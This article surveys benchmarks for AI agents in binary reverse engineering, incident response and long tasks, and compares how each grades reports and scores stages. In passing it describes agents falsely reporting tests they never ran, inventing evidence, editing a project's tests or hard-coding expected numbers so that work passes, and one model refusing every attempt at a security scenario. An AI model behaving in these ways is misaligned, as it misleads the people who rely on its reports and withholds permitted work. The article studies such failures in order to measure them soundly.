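| Public gzip encoder with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 solved | 8 of 8 solved | $2.19–2.78 | 10–11 minutes |
| Large private compressor from SRE-Bench | 7 of 8 solved | 3 of 8 solved | $24–31 | 95–97 minutes |

The models solved the small program even though it was new to them, so keeping a program private does not by itself make it hard. Changing some lines of a public program did not make it hard either. The two models performed differently only on the large private program, so a benchmark built in either of the other two ways, which take less work, would have ranked them as equals.

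The experiment is less conclusive about why the gzip variant was easy. Spence and colleagues attribute this to gzip's public source code, which the models had probably seen in training. But the SRE-Bench compressor combines six modified compression methods with its own error correction, and this more complicated design could explain some of the difference. A cleaner test would compare gzip with a newly written program of the same size and complexity. The experiment also covers only one domain and two models.

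### Limits of SRE-Bench

The benchmark's main limit is its small number of programs. Up to 16 of the 262 binaries come from the same source code, so the binaries are not independent tests. The programs in a domain also share a design. The game, for example, behaves identically in all four languages, so a model that is bad at it will do badly on 64 binaries, almost a quarter of the benchmark. The scores are good evidence of how models do on these five designs, but weaker evidence of how they would do on others.

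The programs are about 30 to 470 times as long as those in earlier benchmarks of this kind, but still small compared with commercial software, which can run to millions of lines. The malware only simulates harm. There is no human baseline, so it is unclear whether an agent that solves 88% is better or worse than a professional analyst.

The team has not released the binaries or tasks, because publication would let them leak into training data. Other researchers can ask the team to test an agent, but they cannot inspect the tasks or the grader for mistakes.

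### Three smaller benchmarks

CrackMeBench, CREBench and AgentRE-Bench also test agents on binaries. Their programs are much smaller than those in SRE-Bench, and each benchmark gives credit for something different.

| Benchmark | Programs | Average lines of code | Challenges | What the agent must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrackMeBench | 12 | 36 | 12, plus 8 public ones | An input or key generator that the program accepts |
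| AgentRE-Bench | 13 | 64 | 70 tasks | A reconstruction of malware-like protocols and infrastructure |
| CREBench | 48 | 526 | 432 | The cipher, its key, working code and the hidden input |
| SRE-Bench | 19 | 16,916 | 262 binaries, 1,572 tasks | A working program or a sequence of actions |

The figures for AgentRE-Bench come from Spence and colleagues, who add that all its protection fits in 376 lines of code.

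*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses practice programs that check a password, a file or a serial number. The original program checks each answer, so a plausible explanation earns no credit. If the task is to write a key generator, the grader tries it on hidden usernames, so copying one valid example fails. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 main tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. On eight older public puzzles, which were harder, they solved three, two and one respectively.

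Each run lasted at most five minutes, and this shaped the results. Every failed run ended without a single submission. No model ever handed in a wrong answer, so the scores for one submission and for three are identical. David and Gervais also found runs in which the agent had gathered enough evidence to locate the check but kept exploring. The test thus measures how quickly an agent commits to an answer as well as whether it can find one. (Its "pass@3" counts three submissions within one run, whereas SRE-Bench's pass@4 counts four separate runs.)

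*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 432 challenges, one for each combination of 48 standard ciphers, three ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty. An agent gets up to 25 points each for naming the cipher, recovering the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and finding the input that the program accepts. GPT-5.4, the best of eight models, averaged 64 of 100 points, counting the best of three attempts. It found the accepted input in 59% of challenges but got full marks in 41% (177).

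Three human experts averaged 92 points, 28 more than GPT-5.4. However, they worked only on the 48 binaries at one key setting of the hardest level, while the model's average covers all 432. Models score lower at harder levels, so the gap on the same binaries was probably wider. The experts also had two hours per binary and could use the internet freely, and GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model.

CREBench shows how much familiarity with a cipher helps. The eight models averaged 92 points on RC4, a short and very well-known cipher, and 13 on the obscure SC2000. When unsure, they tended to guess a famous cipher. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, wrongly answered AES, the most widely used one, 306 times. Chen and colleagues say that they rewrote all 48 ciphers by hand to limit contamination, while Spence and colleagues describe 39 of the programs as slight modifications of open-source projects. Whichever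 account is right, the ciphers are public standards and recognising them is part of the test, so CREBench is a fair test of cryptographic knowledge but a poor measure of how well a model can analyse an unknown program.

### Where in the process agents fail

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families, the newest of them Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 capture-the-flag puzzles, where the goal is to find hidden text called the flag. To find out where runs went wrong, it divided reverse engineering into eight stages and checked which ones each run reached. Simple rules detected stages that leave a trace, such as running a disassembler. A model judge, which was not told whether the run succeeded, decided whether the agent had shown that it understood the program.

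The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage on the harder of the two puzzle collections, NYU-CTF.

| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the file type and protections | 100% | 99% |
| Disassemble or decompile the program | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the relevant control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
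| State what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the flag | 100% | 0% |

Solved and unsolved runs look alike until the agent has to recognise what the code computes. More than half of the failed runs still went on to build a solver, often without having stated what it should look for. Failed runs also repeated commands and reread the same code, while successful ones moved from reading to writing scripts. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CREBench, where long debugger sessions were typical of runs that had stopped making progress. These patterns don't prove that rereading causes failure, since a harder puzzle would cause both.

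The judge is fairly reliable. It agreed with a human expert, one of the paper's authors, on 53 of 60 decisions about understanding, and most of its errors were too strict. On the easier collection, picoCTF, the pattern reversed, and unsolved runs reached more of the analysis stages than solved ones. Many of these puzzles have a shortcut. The models have also memorized some of the answers. Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF puzzles from the description alone, but recalled no complete flag from NYU-CTF.

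Two smaller studies by the company Ricerca Security used recent contest puzzles. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave 24 of them to three agents, which each solved 14 to 19 with their standard tools. Two reviewers found four recurring weaknesses in the logs of the failed runs. Agents forced unfamiliar code into familiar patterns, trusted tool output or their own guesses without checking them, lost track of earlier evidence, and stuck to plans that were not working. In one puzzle, the decompiler's output suggested that the program used a certain function to check the input. The program never ran that function, but several agents analysed it and derived a wrong answer. Removing the decompiler made little difference overall. Claude Code solved 17 puzzles without it and 15 with it, and Codex solved 14 either way, which suggests that these agents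 could read machine instructions directly.

The second study, *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, looked at longer security tasks that begin with finding a flaw in a compiled program. It recorded the last stage that each of two agents completed on 28 puzzles. One agent found the flaw in 27 puzzles, completed a necessary middle stage in 15, and finished 11. The other found the flaw in 26, completed the middle stage in 18, and finished 16. If the study had scored only whether the agents found the flaw, both would have had nearly perfect scores.

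The studies disagree about whether failing agents need more resources or more skill. Benkraouda and colleagues gave failed runs a larger budget, more rounds or an instruction not to give up. Only 10–15% of the failures became successes, so they conclude that the limit is competence. The extra resources may have helped even less than that, because each configuration was run only once and some of the failed runs might have succeeded on a second try anyway. But the budget rose only from $3 to $5 per puzzle. Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time on unsolved puzzles from one hour to two, and the totals rose from 11 to 16 and from 16 to 23, although the fresh attempts may explain some of the gain. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 5.8% to 55.8% when only its effort setting changed. A $5 budget is too small to show that competence is the limit, at least for models that can use a much larger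 one.

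## How is the written report graded?

SRE-Bench and the smaller binary benchmarks grade things that a program can check, such as a decoder, a key or an accepted password. An analyst also has to explain the findings, and explanations are much harder to check. A correct report on the `wxlog` job must give the right record length, but it can be written in many ways. One report might describe the fields in order, and another might open with the temperature and put the rest in a table. Comparing their wording with a reference report would be a poor test of correctness, as text overlap was for BinMetric's assembly programs.

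A report can also be well written but poorly supported. Suppose an agent guesses which two bytes hold the temperature, never runs the experiment, and writes that testing confirmed the result. If the guess is right, a grader that looks only for the correct fact would give full credit, and the engineer would trust the report more than it deserves. Benchmarks for written work therefore break grading into many small questions, which a model judge usually answers.

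### SecRespond: a checklist for incident reports

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents investigate a computer after a break-in. The agent receives a read-only copy of the computer's disk and alerts and scan results from a security product. It keeps a progress log and writes four documents: a report on the intrusion, one on software vulnerabilities, one on weak settings, and a plan for repairing the damage.

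Each of the 10 scenarios is a cloud server that the team set up and then attacked over a network. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions trigger alerts. The rest leave traces on the disk, so an agent that only restates the alerts will miss most of the attack. In one scenario, the attacker enters through a database that has no password, plants a login key and installs a hidden cryptocurrency miner. The agent gets two alerts, both about the attacker's remote connection, and has to find the key and the miner on its own.

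Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the 10 scenarios. Each checkpoint carries up to three points for detection and two for planning, though some are scored on only one of these. The last column of the table shows how the points could apply to the planted key.

| Point | What the documents must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Identify the problem | Mention the unknown login key |
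| Evidence | Cite a file, log line or setting | Name the file that contains the key |
| Attribution | Link the problem to its true cause | Trace the key to the open database, not to a guessed password |
| Correctness | Propose a repair that works | Remove the key |
| Completeness | Cover verification, special cases and side effects | Confirm that the key no longer works and that legitimate users can still log in |

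The judge can give credit only for what the documents state, so an agent gets none for a check it probably made but didn't write down. The detection score is zero if the report includes an invented file, log entry or vulnerability. The planning score is zero if the plan fails to warn that an action it recommends could destroy data or interrupt a service.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) grade every checkpoint separately, and the benchmark averages their scores. Wang and colleagues tested 23 models in the same harness, and the table shows a selection. Most of the 23 now have newer successors.

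| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine scenarios) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

No model found and planned for everything in any scenario. Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one scenario, and it came first partly because its average leaves that scenario out. Counting that scenario as zero would lower its two scores to about 71% and 59%, and its rank by their average from first to seventh.

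On average, agents earned 75.4% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a restart or a cleanup. A conventional scanner that matches known patterns scored much lower on both, at 43.6% and 2.1%.

Every model scored lower on planning than on detection. Wang and colleagues explain that agents usually propose the obvious first fix, such as stopping the miner, and leave out later steps such as changing stolen passwords or checking that the fix worked. But the grading may exaggerate this weakness. A plan must include verification steps to earn the completeness point, but agents in the eight Linux scenarios are asked for a prioritised plan and aren't told to include verification.

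A follow-up experiment partly supports this reading. The team gave agents written procedures from a working incident-response group, including templates for the report and the plan but no facts about the scenarios. GPT-5.4's planning score in one scenario rose from 26% to 83%, probably in part because the agent learned what a complete plan should contain. The procedures also improved the investigation itself, raising Opus 4.7's detection score for hidden ways back in from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 11 and 12 points in two scenarios.

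Because the judge reads only the documents, a missing finding can mean that the agent never looked or that it looked and didn't report what it found. Both are equally bad for the reader, but they are different problems for a developer trying to improve the agent, who can tell them apart only by reading the transcript.

### Task Tiger: points for evidence, deductions for errors

SecRespond mostly rewards what a report gets right, but *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) proposes deducting points for errors. The paper describes SOC-bench, a planned benchmark with five tasks modelled on the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline company. In Task Tiger, the agent acts as a senior analyst who has to work out how the attack happened. SOC-bench was still a conceptual design in March 2026,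 and the paper reports no runs or model scores.

The agent would receive 11 kinds of data, including network recordings, system logs, disk images and malware samples, with a lot of irrelevant material mixed in. It would hand in three things:

- **Sources (15 points):** a list of the relevant data sources and how they relate to one another. An irrelevant source costs two points and a false relationship one.
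- **Threat graph (35 points):** a diagram in which the nodes are things such as computers and files, and the edges are events that connect them. Each node and edge must cite its sources. Most errors cost one point, including a citation that doesn't support the claim.
- **Executive summary (50 points):** one paragraph that says how the attacker first got in. Naming the wrong entry point costs 25 points, and so does giving too little evidence.

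The threat graph makes part of the report much easier to grade, because a program could compare its nodes and edges with a reference graph. `findings.json` serves the same purpose for the weather program. The paragraph, which accounts for half the points, still needs a judge who can decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

Deductions discourage an agent from listing every possible answer in the hope that some are right. But the published score table includes no penalty for omissions. Applied literally, it would deduct nothing from a graph consisting of one correct node, so the designers would need to add a rule for missing items before anyone could use the scores. The summary scoring has a similar problem, because a well-documented case for the wrong entry point would apparently get 25 of the 50 points, the same as a correct answer with no evidence.

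### PaperBench: a tree of yes-or-no questions

A long piece of work may need hundreds of criteria, which *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) organises as a tree. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch and reproducing the results. They submitted code rather than a report, but the grading method works for any complex product.

The top of each tree is the whole replication. Below it are the paper's main contributions, then more specific outcomes, and at the bottom are requirements, called leaves, that a submission either passes or fails. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. The team kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could probably check each one in under 15 minutes. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

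Each item has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the other items under the same parent, and an item's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a tree has two branches with weights of 3 and 1, and a submission scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second. The submission's overall score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

The judge grades some leaves on whether the code appears to implement a method correctly, some on whether it ran, and some on whether the results match the paper. For the last two kinds, the benchmark runs the submission again on a fresh machine, so an agent can't just write the expected numbers into a file. A cheaper version of the benchmark keeps only the first kind. Its scores for the model o1 had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores on the full version, so a judge's opinion of unexecuted code was a weak guide to whether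 the replication worked.

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge that grades each leaf of the rubric separately. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the rubric, the leaf's requirement and the ten files it ranked as most relevant. With o3-mini as the judge, grading cost about $66 per submission.

The team checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on a separate set of submissions called JudgeEval. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes and falls when the judge passes bad work or fails good work. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing and 0.59 for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Starace and colleagues call it a reasonable stand-in for a person. It still gets many individual leaves wrong, so the total is more trustworthy than any single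 verdict, as long as the errors aren't all too lenient or all too harsh. The best agent in 2025, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

### AA-Briefcase: criteria plus comparison

A list of criteria can miss qualities that are hard to write down in advance, such as how well a report explains the required facts. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, combines yes-or-no criteria with direct comparisons between agents. Its 91 private tasks, divided among four projects, require the agent to search hundreds of messages, spreadsheets and other files to produce documents such as financial models and board presentations.

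According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the criteria cover whether the agent followed instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. In the comparisons, a judge sees two agents' work on the same task and decides which has the better analysis and, separately, which has the better presentation. Either decision can be a tie.

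The results become Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a model gains points by beating others. Pass rates on the criteria count toward the same rating through simulated matches between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with 1811. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 1796, a gap within the margin of error.

An Elo rating only measures how a model does against other models. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but met all the criteria on 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met more than half of them. A company needs the 3% figure, rather than the rating, to decide whether it can send out a report unread. The rating is more useful for choosing between models when none is good enough to work alone.

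The judge that applies the criteria can't check the agent's citations against their sources, because it receives the agent's work but not the files the work cites. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the judge's instructions, which require it to accept a citation that is specific and well formed. The judge can catch a wrong figure if a criterion states the correct one, but an invented source for some other claim could pass unnoticed.

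### No benchmark for both the binary and the report

No public benchmark appears to grade both an agent's analysis of a compiled program and its written report on that program. SRE-Bench includes compiled programs but no written reports. In SecRespond, agents report on an intrusion on a whole computer and don't have to reverse-engineer a program. Task Tiger would include malware samples in its data, but nobody seems to have built it yet.

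Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) has a similar chain of steps in the opposite direction, from a written report to working code. It gives the agent 37 published reports and other references on attacks, along with logs that contain traces of a simulated attack. The agent finds the relevant report, identifies the attack techniques, chooses the right logs, tests searches on them and writes a rule to detect the attack.

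Grading is easier here because the final product is a rule that a program can run as a search on the logs. The program counts how many attack records the search finds and how many harmless ones it picks up by mistake. A model judge, GPT-5-Mini, grades only the choice of report and a second version of the rule in a general-purpose format. The finished rules account for 65% of the score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, with 0.637 out of 1 on 50 tasks.

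*RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing benchmark because it grades written reports. Its system writes about security flaws in the style of Google's Project Zero security research team. Two model judges score each report from 0 to 10 on structure, factual accuracy, reasoning and the proposed fix. The judges see the code and the correct answer, and a report that invents an official identifier for a flaw gets zero for accuracy. Reports by small open models averaged 54.21% on 105 samples. The samples are source code, although the paper's title mentions binary programs, so the system skips the binary analysis that makes a job like `wxlog` difficult.

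### How well do model judges agree with experts?

The developers of three of these benchmarks compared their judges with people. The measures differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | What people graded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SecRespond | 60 checkpoints, ten runs of each | Correlation 0.96 |
| PaperBench | Submissions, leaf by leaf | F1 score 0.83 |
| CTI-REALM, quality of the rule | 20 samples | Correlation 0.87 |
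| CTI-REALM, choice of report | The same 20 samples | Correlation 0.48 |

SecRespond's result is the best of these. The expert graded without seeing the judges' scores, and their scores differed by an average of 0.15 points on scales of 0–3 and 0–2. The judges were slightly stricter than the expert. However, only one expert graded the reports, so the study can't show how much two experts would have disagreed. High correlations are also easier to reach when many of the reports clearly contain a finding or clearly lack it.

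CTI-REALM shows that one judge can be reliable on one question and poor on another. Chakraborty and colleagues write that security researchers reviewed a sample of its verdicts and confirmed that they matched expert assessment. The figures in Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, the documentation of the public code, support this for the quality of the rule. For the choice of report, however, the judge's scores averaged 0.59 and people's averaged 0.70, and the two were weakly correlated. This part is worth 12.5% of the total, so Inspect Evals estimates that the bias changes the total by about 0.013 points and considers it unlikely to change the ranking. That is reasonable for averages over 50 tasks, but the partial score is a poor measure for a developer trying to find out where an agent went wrong. All 20 samples came from one model, o3, so the check may not hold for reports in another model's style.

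Nobody seems to have published an expert check of a judge that grades finished reports on binaries. The closest evidence is the expert check of Reveree's judge, but that judge read records of agents' work rather than reports.

A plausible explanation for the differences is that judges do better with narrow questions that have a clear answer, such as whether a report names a particular file, than with matters of degree, such as how relevant a source is. The evidence for this is thin, because the benchmarks also differ in their judges and subject matter.

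### Known biases and attempted remedies

Model judges tend to favour longer and more structured answers. Grading a report against specific questions should reduce this bias, since extra pages add no points unless they answer one of the questions. AA-Briefcase grades presentation separately from analysis for a similar reason. Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a set of health conversations.

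A model acting as judge may give higher scores to text from itself or related models. SecRespond's three judges come from different companies, and none gave noticeably higher scores to its own company's models. The GPT judge was the strictest. A strict judge lowers every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking stays the same, but scores from different judges shouldn't be compared.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors peculiar to one judge, but not errors they all share. SecRespond's judges were consistent, with identical scores on 72–75% of checkpoints and rank correlations of 0.86–0.87. However, three judges that all overrated confident prose would be consistent too. The comparison with a human expert is therefore stronger evidence that the scores are accurate than the agreement among the models.

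Panels also cost more. SecRespond uses three verdicts on every checkpoint. AA-Briefcase also has panels of three, but only one member judges each criterion. That member is the same for every agent, so all agents face the same mix of strict and lenient judges, but there is no second judge to catch a mistake.

Adding judges can't solve the problem of invented evidence if none of them can see the sources. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private legal tasks, checks each document against the task's source files. According to Artificial Analysis, a document that contains a material invention gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. For the `wxlog` report, the equivalent source would be the transcript, which records whether the agent changed those two bytes and ran the program.

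## How do gates and partial credit turn stages into a score?

A benchmark checks the stages of a job and needs a rule to turn the results into a score. The same run can score anything from zero to 80% depending on the rule, and the choice of rule can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Dependencies in the job and gates in the scoring

Some stages can't succeed unless an earlier one has. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company in which agents carry out 175 office and programming tasks. In one task, the agent has to download a database's source code, build the program from it and start the server. The work itself requires this order, since the agent can't build code it hasn't downloaded.

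A gate is part of the scoring rule. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked software engineers to write programming tasks, and 14 of the final 100 have gates. A typical gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests untouched. An agent that edits those tests scores zero, even if its change works, because the project's maintainers would reject the change.

Some gates prevent agents from earning partial credit they don't deserve. In one group of tasks in *Anchor* (2026), the agent has to repair a broken plan, and the score depends partly on how little the agent changes the original. An agent that did nothing would earn credit for this, so a gate sets the score to zero if the broken plan is still in place.

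A scoring rule can also include dependencies between criteria. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) arranges the criteria for each of its 300 browser tasks in a graph. When a criterion fails, every criterion that depends on it also counts as failed. In one task, the agent reads a team chat and creates a file stating that a client meeting has moved to next Thursday. Suppose the graph makes the file's content depend on having read the chat. An agent that writes the correct day without reading the chat then gets no credit for it, whether it guessed the day or found it somewhere else.

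A gate is unfair if it enforces something the task never asked for. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) classes an output-format gate as critical if the instruction states the format, because work in another format doesn't meet the request. If the instruction doesn't mention the format, the same gate is only administrative, and a capable agent can get a zero because of a fault in the benchmark.

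### One run under different rules

A run of a job with five equal stages might fail only the second. In the `wxlog` job, for example, the agent might never find the part of the program that opens the data files, but still work out the format from the sample files and get the experiments, findings and report right. This could not happen if each stage needed the one before it.

All-or-nothing scoring is the strictest rule. WebArena-Pro uses it for its main success rate, and SRE-Bench uses it to count fully solved binaries. A weighted mean gives credit for each completed stage in proportion to its weight. Some benchmarks convert the mean into a pass or fail with a threshold of, for example, 60% in *AgencyBench* (2026) and 95% in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

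*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores MettleBench, a set of engineering tasks, by counting the stages completed before the first incomplete one and dividing by the total number of stages. A later stage therefore earns no credit if an earlier one is incomplete. OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop-computer tasks developed by XLANG Lab, checks the computer's final state against every checkpoint, so the order in which the agent reached them doesn't affect the score (*OSWORLD 2.0*, 2026).

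Xu and colleagues add a bonus for finishing the whole task:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

Vrdoljak and colleagues combine a weighted mean with gates and with "blockers", which cap the score. If cᵢ is the score on criterion i, wᵢ is its weight and κ is the cap, a run earns

- 0 if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σ wᵢcᵢ and κ if a blocker fails;
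- Σ wᵢcᵢ otherwise.

The weights add up to 1, and a cap might be 0.60. The table shows the score under each rule for the run that fails only the second stage.

| Rule | Benchmark | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | WebArena-Pro | One stage failed | 0 |
| Weighted mean | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 4 / 5 | 0.8 |
| Pass at 60% | AgencyBench | 0.8 is above 0.6 | Pass |
| Pass at 95% | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 0.8 is below 0.95 | Fail |
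| Final state, any order | OSWorld 2.0 | 4 / 5 | 0.8 |
| Unbroken series from the start | MettleBench | 1 / 5 | 0.2 |
| Bonus for finishing | TheAgentCompany | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.4 |
| Second stage is a blocker | ExpertCrowd-SWE | 0.8, capped at 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Second stage is a gate | ExpertCrowd-SWE | Gate failed | 0 |

Because of the bonus, completing the last missing stage raises the score by more than that stage's share of the job. If the agent had also completed the second stage, its score in TheAgentCompany would have risen from 0.4 to 1, a gain of three times that stage's share.

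### What partial credit reveals

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows how much the choice of rule matters when tasks are hard. Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on each of its 46 tasks. The reward for a run is

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ,

where rₖ is the score on subtask k, between 0 and 1, and wₖ is its weight. The weights are equal unless the final goal needs to count for more. Some subtasks are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a service responds. Others give credit for coming close, for example to a published result that the agent has to reproduce, or average the agent's success over many rounds of a game. One task resembles the `wxlog` job. The agent has to work out an undocumented configuration format and repair the program that processes it, and hidden tests check the result in five stages.

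Of the 782 runs, 50 (6.4%) reached the pass mark of 0.95, 491 (62.8%) earned partial credit, and 241 (30.8%) scored below 0.05. Only 3.2% of runs earned full marks, so about half of the passing runs still had something missing. Ten of the 17 models did not earn full marks on any task. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks, nine of them with full marks, and had a mean reward of 0.51.

Partial credit distinguishes models with the same pass rate. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both had no passes, but their mean rewards were 0.25 and 0.10. Kimi K2.6 also had five near misses, which Li and colleagues define as runs scoring at least 0.75 but below 0.95. Its highest-scoring near miss reached 0.94. Across all models, there were 90 near misses, almost twice the number of passes.

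The rank correlation between pass rate and mean reward was 0.74. Li and colleagues explain that the rankings can differ because pass rate measures finished work and mean reward measures progress. Chance is another likely reason, since 14 of the 17 models passed three tasks or fewer and one lucky run could move a model several places in the pass-rate ranking. This would lower the correlation even if both scores measured the same ability.

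Partial scores also show how much work remained when an agent stopped. In 14 runs, the agent ended the job early with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. Seven models did this on the same legal task, all scoring between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute these early stops to weak self-checking. But the legal task's instructions may also have left a requirement unclear, since seven models stopped at almost the same point. Only a review of the task could settle which explanation is right.

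### Longer runs and repeated grading

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), the second version of the benchmark, keeps the original 46 tasks, repairs faults in them and in the grading software, and adds 31 more tasks. It also doubles the time limit to three hours and runs the grader every 30 minutes.

In thirty of the new tasks, the agent has to reconstruct a scientific or engineering program. It sees how the program behaves in six scenarios and writes its own version, which the grader tests on three hidden scenarios. The agent can earn partial credit on a six-stage ladder.

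Across 15 models, 192 of 1,145 runs (16.8%) reached 0.95. This is not directly comparable with the 6.4% in the first version, because the models, tasks and time limit all changed. GPT-6-Astra passed 37 of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol passed 32, but their mean rewards were almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.67. GPT-6-Astra's lead came from the reconstruction tasks, where it passed 24 and GPT-5.6-Sol passed 18. GPT-5.6-Sol was slightly ahead on the other 47 tasks.

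The average score on the reconstruction tasks was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with the ladder. If every pass also earned the full ladder score, the failed runs averaged about 0.55 on the ladder. Li and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail grading discards a lot of real progress, but the amount depends on what the ladder's lower stages require. If almost any program that runs can reach the third stage, a score of 0.5 shows little progress.

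Repeated grading shows when runs pass and whether their scores later fall, which a single final score can't. Of the passes, 42% came after the first hour. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these were games and puzzles, where a later move can spoil a good position. Scoring the final state counts this damage, which would be missed if the best score during the run were used instead.

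### Grading the final state, the order or the log

OSWorld 2.0 grades the final state because a long task can be completed correctly in several ways. The median task among its 108 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the company's rules, collect evidence from email and a bank account, respond to a message that arrives during the work, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

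Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Programs check most of them, but some require judgement, such as whether an edited image looks as requested. For these, XLANG Lab uses model judges with yes-or-no checklists. These checks account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of any task's score.

Because so many checkpoints can introduce scoring mistakes, two people completed each task and checked its scoring. XLANG Lab then studied how strong agents solved the task. The reviews looked for ways an agent could earn credit without doing the work, and for correct solutions that lost points. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass.

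The table shows the best result for each model with up to 500 steps per task. Most of these models now have newer successors.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

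GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was about 1.1 times as high as GPT-5.5's, and its completion rate was more than 1.5 times as high. XLANG Lab concludes that extra computation raises partial credit more than completion, but in its own comparison the completion rate differed more. The comparison can't show the effect of extra computation alone, because the models are different.

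MettleBench grades each task in stages, using a hidden, ordered list of requirements. Zhuang and colleagues adapted its 82 tasks from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. When a submission fails, the agent learns the first unmet requirement and can keep working. The run ends when the agent succeeds or when five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

This feedback makes it reasonable to count only the unbroken series, because it gives the agent a reason to work through the requirements in order. The rule is harsh on an agent that breaks finished work. If the first requirement fails at the end of the run, progress is zero even if the agent has met all the others. The feedback also makes success easier than in a benchmark where the agent has to notice its own mistakes, so completion rates from the two kinds of benchmark aren't comparable.

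Using the same basic harness, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks and GLM-5.1 completed 59.8%. Their average progress differed more, at 81.4% and 75.1%, because GPT-5.4 got further in the runs it failed. Those runs met 50.8% of the requirements in order, compared with 38.1% for GLM-5.1's failed runs. Each of these last two figures comes from only about 30 runs, so the gap between them is modest evidence of a real difference.

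Some progress doesn't show in the final state, so a grader has to find it in the record of the run. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) do this for DeepRed, a benchmark of ten security puzzles on isolated virtual machines. They divided a published solution to each puzzle into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service on the target machine. An agent earns a point for reaching each checkpoint, whichever tool it uses.

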